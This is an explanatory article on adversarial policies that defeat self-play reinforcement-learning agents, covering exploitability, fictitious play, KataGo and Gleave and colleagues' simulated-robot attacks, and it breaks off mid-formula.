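# Adversarial policies that defeat self-play reinforcement learning agents

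## What is an adversarial policy, and why was self-play expected to guard against one?

An adversarial policy is a way of playing a game that beats a particular opponent by provoking its mistakes. A learning algorithm finds the policy by playing that opponent repeatedly, and the result may otherwise be a poor player. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained such policies against simulated robots. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained them against KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In both cases, the losing agent had learned by self-play, which means playing against current or past copies of itself. There were good reasons, including a theorem, to expect self-play to leave no such weakness.

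### Agents, games and exploitability

An agent is a player in a game, and its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) defines a policy as a probability distribution over the available actions in each state, so a policy can include deliberate randomness. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, receives rewards (say 1 for a win and −1 for a loss), and adjusts its policy to raise the total reward it can expect. When the policy is a neural network, a function with very many adjustable weights, researchers call this deep reinforcement learning.

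In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. A small game of this kind fits into a table, the payoff matrix A, whose entries give the winnings of the player who chooses the row. For rock-paper-scissors the matrix is:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A strategy x is a list of probabilities, one for each row. A best response to a strategy is whatever scores highest against it. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so that neither player can gain by changing alone. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has an equilibrium, with a definite value v*, the average payoff to the row player when both sides play perfectly. Cloud, Wang and Kerr (2022), in *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*, define the exploitability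 of a strategy as the distance between that value and the worst the strategy can suffer:

exploitability(x) = v* − minⱼ (xᵀA)ⱼ

Here (xᵀA)ⱼ is the average payoff of x against an opponent who always chooses column j.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock 60% of the time, and paper and scissors 20% each. This player breaks even against constant rock, gains 0.4 points a game against constant scissors, and loses 0.4 against constant paper, since 0.6 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = −0.4. The value of the game is 0, so the player's exploitability is 0.4. A player who chooses each move a third of the time scores 0 on average against every strategy and has an exploitability of 0.

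Constant paper, the best response in this example, loses every game to constant scissors, so its exploitability is 1, far worse than that of the player it beats. An opponent can therefore defeat a strong player and still lose to weak ones.

### Self-play and the problem of cycles

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes self-play as a loop that trains a new agent to beat the current one, replaces the current agent with the new one, and repeats. This is attractive because the opponent always has about the right strength. An agent beats a much weaker opponent almost regardless of what it does, so the results contain hardly any information about how to improve.

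Self-play works well when strength is a single quantity. The Elo ratings of chess and Go players are based on this idea. Each player has one number, and the chance that one player beats another depends only on the difference between their numbers. If so, an agent that beats its predecessor also beats every earlier version. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that self-play takes this property, called transitivity, for granted. Transitivity fails when results form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Balduzzi and colleagues also prove that any game between agents, written as a function of the two agents' parameters, splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part, and they remark that few games are purely one or the other.

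Rock-paper-scissors is a purely cyclic game. If self-play starts with an agent that always plays rock, the agent that beats it plays paper, the next plays scissors, and the next plays rock again. Each agent beats the one before it, but exploitability stays at 1 throughout. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) reports the same behaviour in an experiment with a variant of the game, where saved versions of a naive self-play agent alternated between losing to and beating one another. The saved versions did rather well as a group because they included a rock player, a paper player and a scissors player. A mixture of those three is an equilibrium, although no single version was close to one.

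Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, uses that observation. In each round, a player chooses the best response to the average of the opponent's past play. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains the name: each player acts as if the others followed a fixed strategy, although they are adapting too. In *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, Yuanhao Wang (2025) works out the exact sequence of moves in rock-paper-scissors when ties between best responses go to rock first and then to paper. Both players choose rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, paper nine times, and so on. The runs keep getting longer, but each has less effect on the average. After 9 rounds, the counts for rock, paper and scissors are 1, 3 and 5, and the averaged strategy has an exploitability of 2/9, or about 0.22. After 900 rounds, the counts are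 280, 300 and 320, and the exploitability is about 0.022.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average strategies converge to an equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game, so their exploitability goes to zero. Her theorem is the main formal support for the idea that self-play produces players whom nobody can exploit. But it applies only to the average over all rounds. In rock-paper-scissors, the strategy of the latest round is still pure rock, pure paper or pure scissors, and any opponent who knows which one it is can win every game.

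Convergence can also be very slow. In the example, a tenfold reduction in exploitability took a hundred times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play always does at least that well. Yuanhao Wang refuted the conjecture with a game of ten moves per player in which a tenfold reduction takes about a thousand times as many rounds. The general upper bound on exploitability that follows from Robinson's proof is much weaker, shrinking as t^(−1/(m+n−2)), where t is the number of rounds and m and n are the numbers of moves open to the two players. With a thousand moves each, halving the bound would take 2^1998 times as many rounds. Actual games may converge far faster than this worst case, but the bound doesn't guarantee convergence in a practical number of rounds for games the size of Go.

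### From altered pixels to hostile opponents

The idea of attacking a trained network with an input made for the purpose came from image recognition. An adversarial example is an image with a small alteration, often invisible to a person, that makes a classifier give the wrong label. One cheap recipe is the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes how the classifier's error J would change with each pixel of the image x, then moves every pixel by the same tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the error:

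η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct answer and η for the alteration. Small changes suffice because they add up. If the output were simply a weighted sum of the inputs, shifting each input by ε in the harmful direction would move the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and that sum grows with the number of inputs.

In 2017 two groups applied the method to agents. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked agents trained with three different learning algorithms to play four Atari games from the screen image. The agents' input was the last four frames at 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1. Changing each number by 0.001 cut the score by half or more in many cases. That change is too small for an ordinary 8-bit image to represent, since its brightness levels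 are about 0.004 apart. The attack was weaker, but often still worked, when the researchers computed the changes on a different network that they had trained for the same game.

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, compared crafted alterations to the frames an agent sees with random noise, using an agent that plays Pong. Mild noise made little difference, while crafted alterations defeated the agent at far lower intensities. Kos and Song also found that altering about 120 frames a game, when the agent's own estimate of its prospects was high, did much more damage than altering every tenth frame, which came to about the same number.

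All of these attacks assume that the attacker can edit what the agent sees. Gleave and colleagues objected that real attackers can rarely do this. A pedestrian can change the image in a car's camera by stepping into the road, but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building vanish. A trader can place orders that appear in a rival's data feed, but cannot alter third parties' orders. They therefore allowed the attacker only to act in the environment it shares with the victim. The adversary makes moves that any player could make, and the victim's observations of the game remain accurate.

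The victim's policy stays fixed while the adversary learns. Gleave and colleagues defend this as realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it. Fixing the policy also simplifies the mathematics. Suppose the game moves from state s to a new state according to a rule T(s, a, b), where a is the adversary's action and b is the victim's. If the victim draws b from an unchanging policy, the adversary can treat the victim as part of the environment. The adversary then faces a one-player problem, to which ordinary reinforcement learning applies without modification.

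Attackers differ in how much they can find out about the victim. In the robot experiments, they had black-box access, meaning they saw only the victim's actions. Wang and colleagues assumed gray-box access, in which the attacker can also run the victim's network on any input but cannot read its weights. Anyone who owns a copy of a Go program has at least this level of access.

The restriction to legal play excludes some results that look similar. Lan and coauthors showed in 2022 that adding two well-chosen moves to the board can make KataGo play badly when it searches little. Wang and colleagues reply that an attacker who could dictate the opponent's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. They also don't count training a program that is simply better at Go as an attack. They look for a loop in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats a third player, and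 that third player beats the adversary. Such a loop is evidence that the adversary wins by exploiting a specific flaw in its victim and relies little on general skill.

### The rules of Go

Go is an old East Asian board game for two players, Black and White, who take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid. The standard board has 19 lines each way, and Black moves first. Stones do not move once placed. Stones of one colour that connect along the lines form a group, and the empty points directly next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures it and removes all its stones, so even a large group can be lost in a single move.

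A group's long-term survival usually depends on its eyes, which are empty points or small empty areas that it surrounds. The opponent normally cannot play inside an eye, because the new stone would have no liberties, unless the move captures the group by filling its last liberty. A group with two separate eyes is called alive. It is safe because the opponent would have to fill both eyes and can fill neither first. A group that cannot avoid capture is called dead, even while its stones are still on the board.

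Some captures could repeat forever. In a ko, Black captures a single White stone, and White could immediately retake the capturing stone and restore the previous position. The ko rule forbids this, so White must play elsewhere before retaking, ideally making a threat that Black has to answer. The more general superko rule, as described in a University of Alberta summary, bars any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position.

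A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each side counts its stones on the board plus the empty points that only its own colour surrounds. White receives a fixed bonus, the komi, for moving second. With the komi of 6.5 that Wang and colleagues used, Black needs 184 of the board's 361 points to win, which leaves White with 177 points plus the komi, or 183.5. When players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and places several handicap stones before White's first move. The American Go Association's concise rules (AGA, 1991) include this arrangement.

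Human players end a game of Go by agreeing which stones are dead and removing them. Programs generally play under the Tromp–Taylor rules, which John Tromp sets out on his page *The game of Go*, and computer matches usually score the board as it stands. Wang and colleagues used a modified version of these rules, on which KataGo had trained, that removes enemy stones only where an algorithm can prove that the surrounding group would survive even if its owner passed every turn. Without that proof, a stone that any human would call dead can still deprive the opponent of points.

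### How an AlphaZero-style program plays and learns

Programmers wrote strong chess programs by hand for decades but could not do the same for Go. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody could find successful rules of thumb for judging Go positions, so programs had to learn them from data or from self-play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from only the rules. In 100-game matches, it lost no games to the chess program Stockfish and beat an earlier DeepMind Go program 60 to 40.

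*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (David Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, an open-source program that uses the same approach. Starting from random play, it reached superhuman strength after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. The KataGo project has continued the training on contributors' computers, and Wang and colleagues considered it the strongest publicly available Go program when they attacked it.

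Both programs contain one neural network with two main outputs, or heads. Given a position, the policy head assigns a probability to each possible next move, and the value head estimates who will win. A program can play straight from the policy head, without looking ahead at all. It plays better if it uses both heads to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each pass, or playout, starts from the current position and walks down the tree. At every step KataGo chooses the move c with the highest score

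V(c) + 1.1 · P(c) · √N / (1 + N(c))

where V(c) is the average value of the positions examined so far beyond that move, P(c) is the policy head's probability for it, N(c) is the number of playouts that have already gone through it, and N is the total for all the moves at that point. When the walk leaves the tree, the program adds the new position, runs the network on it and updates the averages along the path. The number of positions that the program examines in this way before each move is its number of visits. It then normally plays the move that attracted the most.

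The second term of the score directs playouts towards moves that the policy head rates as probable and towards moves that have had few playouts. The search therefore inherits the network's biases. Suppose that the leading move has an average value of 0.50, and that an unexamined move has a provisional value of 0.30 and a policy probability of one in a thousand. The unexamined move gets its first playout only when 1.1 × 0.001 × √N closes the 0.20 gap, which takes about 33,000 playouts. More search eventually corrects the network's errors, but slowly where the network has given a good move a very low probability. An attacker who wants to use this kind of search has to alter it, because the standard version models the opponent as a copy of the player.

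Training turns the search into a teacher. The program begins with random weights and plays both sides of a game, using the search for every move. At the end it records the result z (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw) alongside each position, together with π, the share of visits that each move received. It then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

in which v is the output of the value head and p that of the policy head. The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result. The second pulls the policy towards the moves that the search preferred, and the third keeps the weights small. A better network makes for a better search, whose games then serve to train the next network. Since there is a danger that the program will only ever study moves it already likes, KataGo mixes random noise into the policy at the start of each full search during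 training. Its main 2019 run went through this cycle over 4.2 million games.

### Why self-play looked like a safeguard

A program trained by self-play has spent millions of games facing an opponent that is exactly as strong as itself and is trying to beat it. Wang and colleagues explain why one might expect this to make the program robust. Self-play tends to turn up exploits that are easy to find, and training then removes them. Developers can make image classifiers harder to fool, though with some drawbacks, by training them on adversarial examples, and self-play looks like a built-in version of this. Fictitious play, an idealised form of self-play, provably converges to an equilibrium.

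Cycles might seem less of a worry in Go than in rock-paper-scissors. Go hides nothing from either player, so a perfect player would not need randomness, and a cycle can occur only among players who are all imperfect. Wojciech Czarnecki and coauthors argued in 2020 that real games such as Go become more transitive as skill rises. On that view, cycles should appear among beginners, while superhuman programs should rank in a consistent order of strength. Heinrich and Silver wrote in 2016 that learning methods had come close to optimal play in classical games without hidden information, and that the difficulty lay in games with hidden information, such as poker.

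However, AlphaZero-style programs do not follow the procedure in the theorem, which requires each player to respond to the average of all past play. AlphaZero generates its games with the latest version of its network, as Silver and colleagues explain, and KataGo learns from a moving window of recent games. The developers release a late network, which corresponds more to the last round of fictitious play than to the average in Robinson's proof. Other training methods make more use of past versions. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) describes a form of fictitious self-play that improves an agent against its whole history, weighting old versions equally or favouring recent ones, and other researchers train whole populations of agents. But training against old versions is not enough to prevent these defeats, since the robots that Gleave and colleagues defeated had trained against randomly chosen old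 versions of their opponents.

A deeper gap is that fictitious play assumes each player can find the best response, meaning the strongest possible reply. A neural network learns its replies from the games it plays, and two copies of the same program tend to play into positions that both rate as sensible. Lines of play that neither copy would choose contribute almost nothing to training, so a serious misjudgement there can survive any number of games. Heinrich and Silver cite a 2006 result by Leslie and Collins that fictitious play still converges with approximate best responses, provided the errors shrink towards zero as play continues. Nobody has shown that this happens for a deep network in a large game.

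Heinrich and Silver found that even in a small game, whether self-play converges can depend on how the agent's past behaviour is stored. They trained one network to approximate the best response and another to imitate the agent's average past behaviour, and tested the pair on Leduc poker, a toy game with a six-card deck. The pair came close to an equilibrium, with an exploitability of 0.06, but training diverged when the researchers replaced the memory of all past behaviour with a window of recent behaviour.

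Researchers could measure exploitability in Leduc poker, but Go has about 10^172 possible positions, and nobody can compute an exact best response to a Go program. An adversarial policy gives a lower bound on the program's exploitability. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players alternate colours, two perfect players would average 0.5 each. An adversary that wins 90% of its games holds the victim to 0.1, so the victim's exploitability is at least 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. A failed attack doesn't give an upper bound, because there may be a better adversary that nobody has trained yet.

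## How did a robot that never stands up defeat trained opponents?

Gleave and colleagues obtained lower bounds of this kind in 2019 by attacking simulated robots that play simple sports. In one game, a blocker tries to keep a runner from crossing a finish line. Their adversarial blocker drops to the floor and never gets up or touches the runner, yet the runner fails to cross in 86% of games. The upright blocker from the runner's own self-play training stops the runner in 47% of games.

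### The games and the victims

*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) introduced the robots, which were created at OpenAI to find out whether competition in simple games could teach complicated movement. They exist only in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that advances in small timesteps. At every timestep, the policy receives numbers describing the robot's own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints, and sets the forces at the robot's powered joints. The humanoid has 17 powered joints, and the four-legged "ant" has 8.

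Gleave and colleagues attacked eleven victims in four games:

| Game | Victim's task | How the adversary wins | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You Shall Not Pass** | Run across a finish line | The runner does not get there | 1 |
| **Kick and Defend** | Kick a ball into a goal | No goal, provided the goalie stays near the goalposts | 3 |
| **Sumo Humans** | Bring down the other wrestler | The victim falls and the adversary is still standing | 3 |
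| **Sumo Ants** | The same, with ant bodies | The same | 4 |

Each victim had trained alongside an opponent for 680 million to 1,360 million timesteps. The main reward came at the end of a game, typically +1000 for a win and −1000 for a loss. An agent that cannot yet stand will almost never win by accident, so Bansal and colleagues also rewarded basic skills such as standing and moving forward, and phased this reward out over the first 10–15% of training.

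The agents' developers tried to make them robust by training them against random old versions of their opponents, because training against the newest version alone worked badly. In a comparison of four ways of choosing opponents in humanoid sumo, agents trained against only the newest version won 25% of their games on average, while agents trained against versions from the later half of training won 63%. A sumo agent also coped well with unfamiliar simulated wind. At the weakest force tested, it stayed up for an average of 372 timesteps, compared with 179 for an agent that had only learned to walk.

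Some of the rewards encouraged the victims' opponents to stay on their feet. A blocker that stopped the runner earned +1000 if it was standing at the end and 0 if not. A successful goalie earned an extra 500 for still standing and another 500 for touching the ball. Bansal and colleagues added the goalie's bonuses because they made its play look more realistic.

### Turning a two-player game into a one-player problem

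Because the victim's policy is fixed, the adversary can treat the victim as part of the environment. Gleave and colleagues write this out with α for the adversary and ν for the victim. They build the victim's policy π_ν into the game's transition rule T and the adversary's reward R_α:

T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_ν)

R′_α(s, a_α, s′) = R_α(s, a_α, a_ν, s′)

where s′ is the next state and a_ν ~ π_ν(· | s), meaning that the victim's action is a random draw from its policy in state s. The left-hand sides contain only the adversary's action, so the runner's reaction to a movement has the same status as gravity. The adversary looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

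Σₜ γᵗ R′_α(s⁽ᵗ⁾, a_α⁽ᵗ⁾, s⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾)

where t counts timesteps and γ, set to 0.99, makes later rewards count for slightly less.

The Safe RL Team's *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, an independent reimplementation of the attack, performs the same step in only a few lines of code. A small program between the adversary and the simulator receives the adversary's action, runs the victim's policy to get the victim's action, and passes both to the simulator. It then returns only the adversary's observation and reward.

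The attacker has only black-box access to the victim but may play as many games against it as it likes. Even an attacker who knew the simulator's physics would not know T_α, because T_α also depends on the victim's policy. The adversary therefore has to learn by trial and error.

The equations assume that the victim's action depends only on the current state. That is true of the runner, but the kickers and wrestlers have recurrent networks, which carry memory from one timestep to the next. For these victims, the state s has to include the contents of that memory. The adversary still faces a one-player problem, but it cannot observe this part of the state.

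### Training the adversary

Gleave and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that had also trained the victims. PPO plays a batch of games with the current policy and estimates the advantage Â of each action, which is how much better the result was than expected. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. To prevent one batch from changing the policy too much, it works with the ratio l between an action's new probability and its old one, and maximises the average of

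min(l · Â, clip(l, 0.8, 1.2) · Â)

where "clip" holds l between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a good action has become 20% more probable, the algorithm gains nothing by raising it further until it has collected new games.

The adversary received a positive reward for a win, a negative one for a loss or a tie, and nothing before the end of the game. It trained for 20 million timesteps in batches of 16,384, or about 1,200 rounds of improvement. Those timesteps amounted to between 1.5% and 3% of the victims' training and took about eight hours on four processor cores.

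The adversary began with random weights against a competent victim. Random movements won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and sumo, so the adversary had very few early wins to learn from. Adam Gleave told the podcast host Filan (2020) that he had expected this simple approach to fail, and that his co-author Michael Dennis was "stubborn enough" to keep trying it.

For each victim, the researchers trained five adversaries from different random starting points and tested the best one over 1,000 games. With that many games, chance could move a win rate of 86% by about two percentage points either way. Choosing the best of five makes the attack look more dependable than a single run would be, but it is a reasonable way to look for a victim's worst case, since a real attacker could do the same.

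### What happened in each game

The clearest result came from the game You Shall Not Pass. The runner got past its normal opponent in about half of their games, but got past the adversary in only 14%. It often fell over, although nothing had touched it. When the researchers hid the adversary's position from the runner, the runner nearly always won, so the adversary's body was not physically in the way.

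In Kick and Defend, the adversarial goalie also falls down and wriggles on the ground with its limbs in odd positions, and it doesn't try to block the ball. In one matchup from Gleave and colleagues' slides, this goalie wins 93% of games, compared with 80% for a normal one, so the kicker's share falls from at most 20% to at most 7%. In videos from a rerun of the code, in Weights & Biases' *Adversarial Policies in Multi-Agent Settings*, kickers hesitate until time runs out, fall on the way to the ball or miss it.

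In both games, the adversary wins by default if the victim achieves nothing. Adam Gleave told Filan that this was a reason to expect a kicker to be harder to train as an adversary, because it would have to disable the goalie and then still get up and score. The researchers tried both roles in early experiments, found that the goalie worked a little better, and did not return to the kicker after improving their method. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether confusing an opponent is enough when the attacker must also do something difficult.

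Sumo is a harder test because a wrestler that falls over loses. Here the adversary kneels in a stable position in the middle of the ring and doesn't try to knock the victim down. Victim 1 tries to tackle the adversary and falls over in 88% of games. The adversary wins only 62% of games against victim 2 and 45% against victim 3. Normal opponents do better against both. For example, a normal opponent wins 71% of games against victim 2.

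Gleave and colleagues had also changed the rules of sumo. In the original version, a game was a draw if a wrestler fell before its opponent had touched it. Under the new rule the wrestler that falls loses, so the adversary can win without contact. The change does not seem especially unfair to the victims. In training they had lost 1000 points for a draw, as many as for a defeat, so they already had good reason to avoid falling over unprovoked. However, their training opponents also lost 1000 points for a draw, so self-play under the original rule gave no agent a reason to practise causing such falls.

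Adversaries mostly failed against ants, and none won more than 12% of its games. An ant adversary has fewer joint positions it can use to influence the victim's observations, and an ant victim is much harder to knock off balance. An ant can stay up by applying constant forces to its joints, whereas a humanoid has to keep correcting its posture.

The reimplementation by the Safe RL Team supports the result in You Shall Not Pass but suggests that the results in the other games are less reliable. Its blocker won 71% of games, again by falling down and moving seemingly at random. In Kick and Defend, the three kickers won 38%, 33% and 18% of games against the adversaries trained to beat them, compared with 58%, 33% and 39% against their usual goalies, so the attack on the second kicker had practically no effect. In sumo, the adversaries won only 12% and 36% of games against victims 2 and 3, and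 none of the attacks on the ants worked.

### Does beating a frozen opponent prove anything?

Arguably, these defeats were bound to happen, because any imperfect policy has some weakness and a learner that can play the same unchanging opponent for 20 million timesteps ought to find one. Adam Gleave had some sympathy for the defeated policies. He told Filan that if somebody could erase his memory after every game of chess and keep playing him, they would probably find a move that reliably made him do something very stupid.

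Gleave and colleagues chose these victims because self-play was supposed to remove such weaknesses, and a policy from a Nash equilibrium would have had no exploit to find (Gleave 2020, *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*). The attack shows that self-play had not brought the victims close to an equilibrium. In You Shall Not Pass, the blocker's side gained 39 percentage points by changing its strategy while the runner kept its own, which is impossible in equilibrium. The runner's exploitability could be more or less than 39 points, because nobody knows how often a perfect runner would beat a perfect blocker. The figure for Sumo is firmer because the game is symmetric, so each side would score 0.5 in equilibrium. Victim 1 scores at most 0.12 against its adversary, so its exploitability is at least 0.5 − 0.12 = 0.38 under the rules of the attack.

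An attacker could really erase a target's memory, as in the comparison with the chess player. Gleave and colleagues point out that anyone can buy a self-driving car and reset it to its factory settings whenever it has learned something. They also suggest that if the target keeps learning and the attacker has no copy of it, the attacker might train an imitation, find an adversarial policy against the imitation, and use that policy on the target until the target adapts. They do not demonstrate this on a target that is still learning.

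Still, knowing that a policy can be exploited tells us little about it. Adam Gleave gave Filan the artificial example of a perfect player with an added component that recognises one particular opponent and resigns. This player would be nearly perfect but would lose to that opponent, even a weak one. An attacker who didn't know about the trigger might never find it. The robots' weaknesses are significant because a standard algorithm found them in a few hours, although self-play had missed them over a far longer period.

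Another experiment helps explain how self-play missed these weaknesses. The researchers took a normal opponent and trained it further against the frozen victim, using their attack method. It did not improve at all, even though it already won many of its games and so had a head start over an adversary trained from scratch. The two agents had reached a local equilibrium, where the small changes that the algorithm tries bring no benefit, although a very different strategy would. Developers who kept running self-play and saw no further progress could easily have concluded that the victim had no serious weakness left.

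The rewards in the original training complicate this explanation. A blocker that stopped the runner while lying on the floor earned 0 instead of +1000, so self-play discouraged the behaviour that later defeated the runner. The adversary's reward did not depend on standing. Gleave describes the adversary and the self-play opponents as having the same rewards, but Bansal and colleagues define the games differently on this point. Even a true equilibrium of the game with the standing condition would not guarantee protection against a blocker that isn't rewarded for standing.

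The failed attempt to improve the normal opponent suggests that this mismatch was not the whole cause. That opponent was also free to lie down once the attack's reward applied, but it did not learn to win that way. However, it started with habits shaped by the earlier rewards. Gleave and colleagues attacked only the agents that OpenAI had released, so their results cannot show how a runner would have fared if its opponents had never had a reason to stay upright. The runner's own reward was the same in both cases. It lost 1000 points whenever it failed to cross the line, whatever the blocker was doing.

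It is also unclear how strong the victims were. Bansal and colleagues had noticed that agents trained for very long specialised too much in beating one opponent and did worse against those from other training runs. In humanoid sumo, an agent that had trained in a pool of three policies beat one that had trained alone. Gleave and colleagues reply that their victims beat a range of opponents, so they did not just depend on a familiar partner. Adam Gleave conceded to Filan that the robots were "not about to win the World Cup", and that nobody had yet attacked a system that could beat strong human players. He suspected that a state-of-the-art neural network would be vulnerable on its own, but that tree search would make the attack much harder, because the attacker would have to fool the program even after it had looked ahead to the consequences of its mistake.

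## Did the victims lose because they saw something unfamiliar?

The runner's usual opponent stands up and fights, while the adversary writhes on the floor. Gleave and colleagues argue that these postures make the runner fall because the adversary's training selected them for their effect on this victim, and that most other strange postures would be harmless. A simpler explanation would be that the postures are off-distribution, meaning unlike the situations the runner met in training, and that neural networks often behave badly on unfamiliar inputs. If unfamiliarity alone were enough, developers could find such weaknesses by testing an agent against random strange behavior, but if Gleave and colleagues are right, they need a search aimed at that particular agent.

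### Hiding the adversary from the victim

The researchers first checked that the adversary wins by influencing what the victim observes. They made a "masked" copy of each victim with the same network weights, but replaced the numbers that give the opponent's position with constants typical of the start of a game. Whatever the blocker did, the masked runner's input showed the blocker in its starting position. The table gives the share of games that the blocker won.

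| | Normal runner | Masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal blocker** | 47% | 78% |
| **Adversary** | 86% | 1% |

The masked runner does much worse than the unmasked runner against a normal blocker, as expected, since it cannot see its opponent. But it wins 99% of games against the adversary. The adversary's body and policy were the same against both runners, so it must have been beating the unmasked runner through what that runner observed. Results in the other games were similar but less clear. The 99% win rate doesn't show that the masked runner is robust in general, because the researchers did not train a new adversary against it, and a blocker that stands up and fights already beats it most of the time.

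These results are not transitive: the adversary beats the normal runner, which narrowly beats the normal blocker, which beats the masked runner, which beats the adversary. Adam Gleave told Filan that before the project he would have guessed that penalty shootouts were mostly transitive, since he had no hope of beating a professional footballer in one.

Gleave and colleagues contrast the runner with an ideal Bayesian agent, which holds a probability for every possibility and updates it correctly. For such an agent, free information never hurts on average, a result they credit to a 1967 paper by I. J. Good. If U(a) is the payoff of action a, and o is an observation that the agent can make before acting, then

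E_o[ maxₐ E[U(a) | o] ] ≥ maxₐ E[U(a)]

The left side is the expected payoff of looking first, and the right side is the expected payoff of acting blind. Looking cannot be worse because the agent can still take the action it would have taken blind. But the runner's success rate fell from 99% to 14% when it could see the adversary.

The contrast is less sharp than it seems, because the theorem is about an average over the situations the agent expects. Against the normal blocker, the runner's success rate rose from 22% to 53% when it could see its opponent. An ideal agent that thought the adversary's behaviour extremely unlikely could also respond badly at first, but it would revise its expectations as the game went on. The runner's network can't do this because it has no memory.

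### Opponents that are strange but not trained to win

Masking hides everything about the adversary's posture, so it cannot distinguish the effect of an unfamiliar posture from the effect of one chosen to do harm. To separate the two, Gleave and colleagues used two untrained opponents, one that moved at random and one that applied no force to its joints. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and sumo, but between 30% and 50% in Kick and Defend. The researchers concluded that most victims cope with off-distribution observations that are not optimised against them.

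You Shall Not Pass supports this conclusion best. A limp blocker can hardly win unless the runner fails by itself, which almost never happened. Yet the runner lost 86% of games to an adversary that was also on the floor. The humanoid sumo result is weaker evidence because a humanoid that moves at random or not at all soon falls over and loses, so these opponents would have done badly even against a confused victim.

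Kick and Defend is harder to interpret. Strange goalies might confuse the kickers, or the kickers might miss just as often with anyone in goal. Adam Gleave used the goalie as his example when he told Filan that the effect was "not just seeing something off distribution". He said the randomly moving goalie looks much like the adversary but did not have the same effect. The random goalie did win less often than the adversary, but Kick and Defend is also the game in which untrained opponents did best. The evidence for the narrower claim therefore comes largely from one runner.

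A later experiment in a different setting found that unfamiliarity alone can cause most of the loss in performance. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) studied agents that play Overcooked, a game about cooking and serving soup. A single network controlled both cooks, and there was no opponent. Before each game, the researchers made up to three small changes to the kitchen, such as leaving an onion on a counter. They chose the changes in three ways: at random, at random from those that rarely arose in the agent's ordinary games, or by calculating which would most disturb the agent's usual actions.

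Rare changes did more harm than ordinary random ones, and calculated changes did the most. But even the ordinary random changes lowered the scores of agents trained by self-play by 74% to 96% across six kitchens, compared with 88% to 99% for the calculated changes. These agents had always started from the same tidy kitchen, whereas the runner had trained against many old versions of its opponent. That may be why random changes hurt them so much more than they hurt the runner, although the two tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

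An effective attack also need not look very strange to its victim. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, limited how often the attacker controls the opponent in RoboSumo, a sumo game for robots with several legs. At each timestep the opponent follows the adversarial policy with probability ε and its normal policy otherwise:

π_α = (1 − ε) · π_normal + ε · π_adversarial

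An attacker with ε = 0.2 won as often as one with full control (ε = 1), but it shifted the distribution of the victim's observations much less. Some of its wins may have come from ordinary sumo, since the opponent played normally 80% of the time. In general, attackers that were harder to notice also won less.

Liu and colleagues also prove that the shift in how often the game visits each state is at most 2γε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount on later rewards. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.2, the bound is 39.6, but the shift can never exceed 2 anyway. The bound guarantees a small shift only when ε is far smaller, so the support for their claim comes from the experiment.

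In a cooperative game, an agent can do very badly with an unfamiliar partner even if the partner doesn't behave absurdly. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a way to search for partners that make an agent do badly without deliberately sabotaging the game. An Overcooked agent trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with the partner found by this search. In one similar failure, each agent waits for the other to move out of the way. That looks more like a conflict between the agents' habits than a reaction to a bizarre posture, so it may not have the same cause as the runner's falls.

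### What happened inside the victim's network

Gleave and colleagues also looked at the victims' activations, the numbers that a network's internal units produce as it turns an observation into an action. At each timestep they recorded two layers of 64 units and joined them into a list h of 128 numbers. They collected 20,000 timesteps of victim 1's play against each opponent in each game, and used the games against one normal opponent to estimate which activations were usual. Their estimate was a Gaussian mixture model:

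p(h) = Σₖ wₖ · N(h; μₖ, Cₖ), for k = 1 to 20

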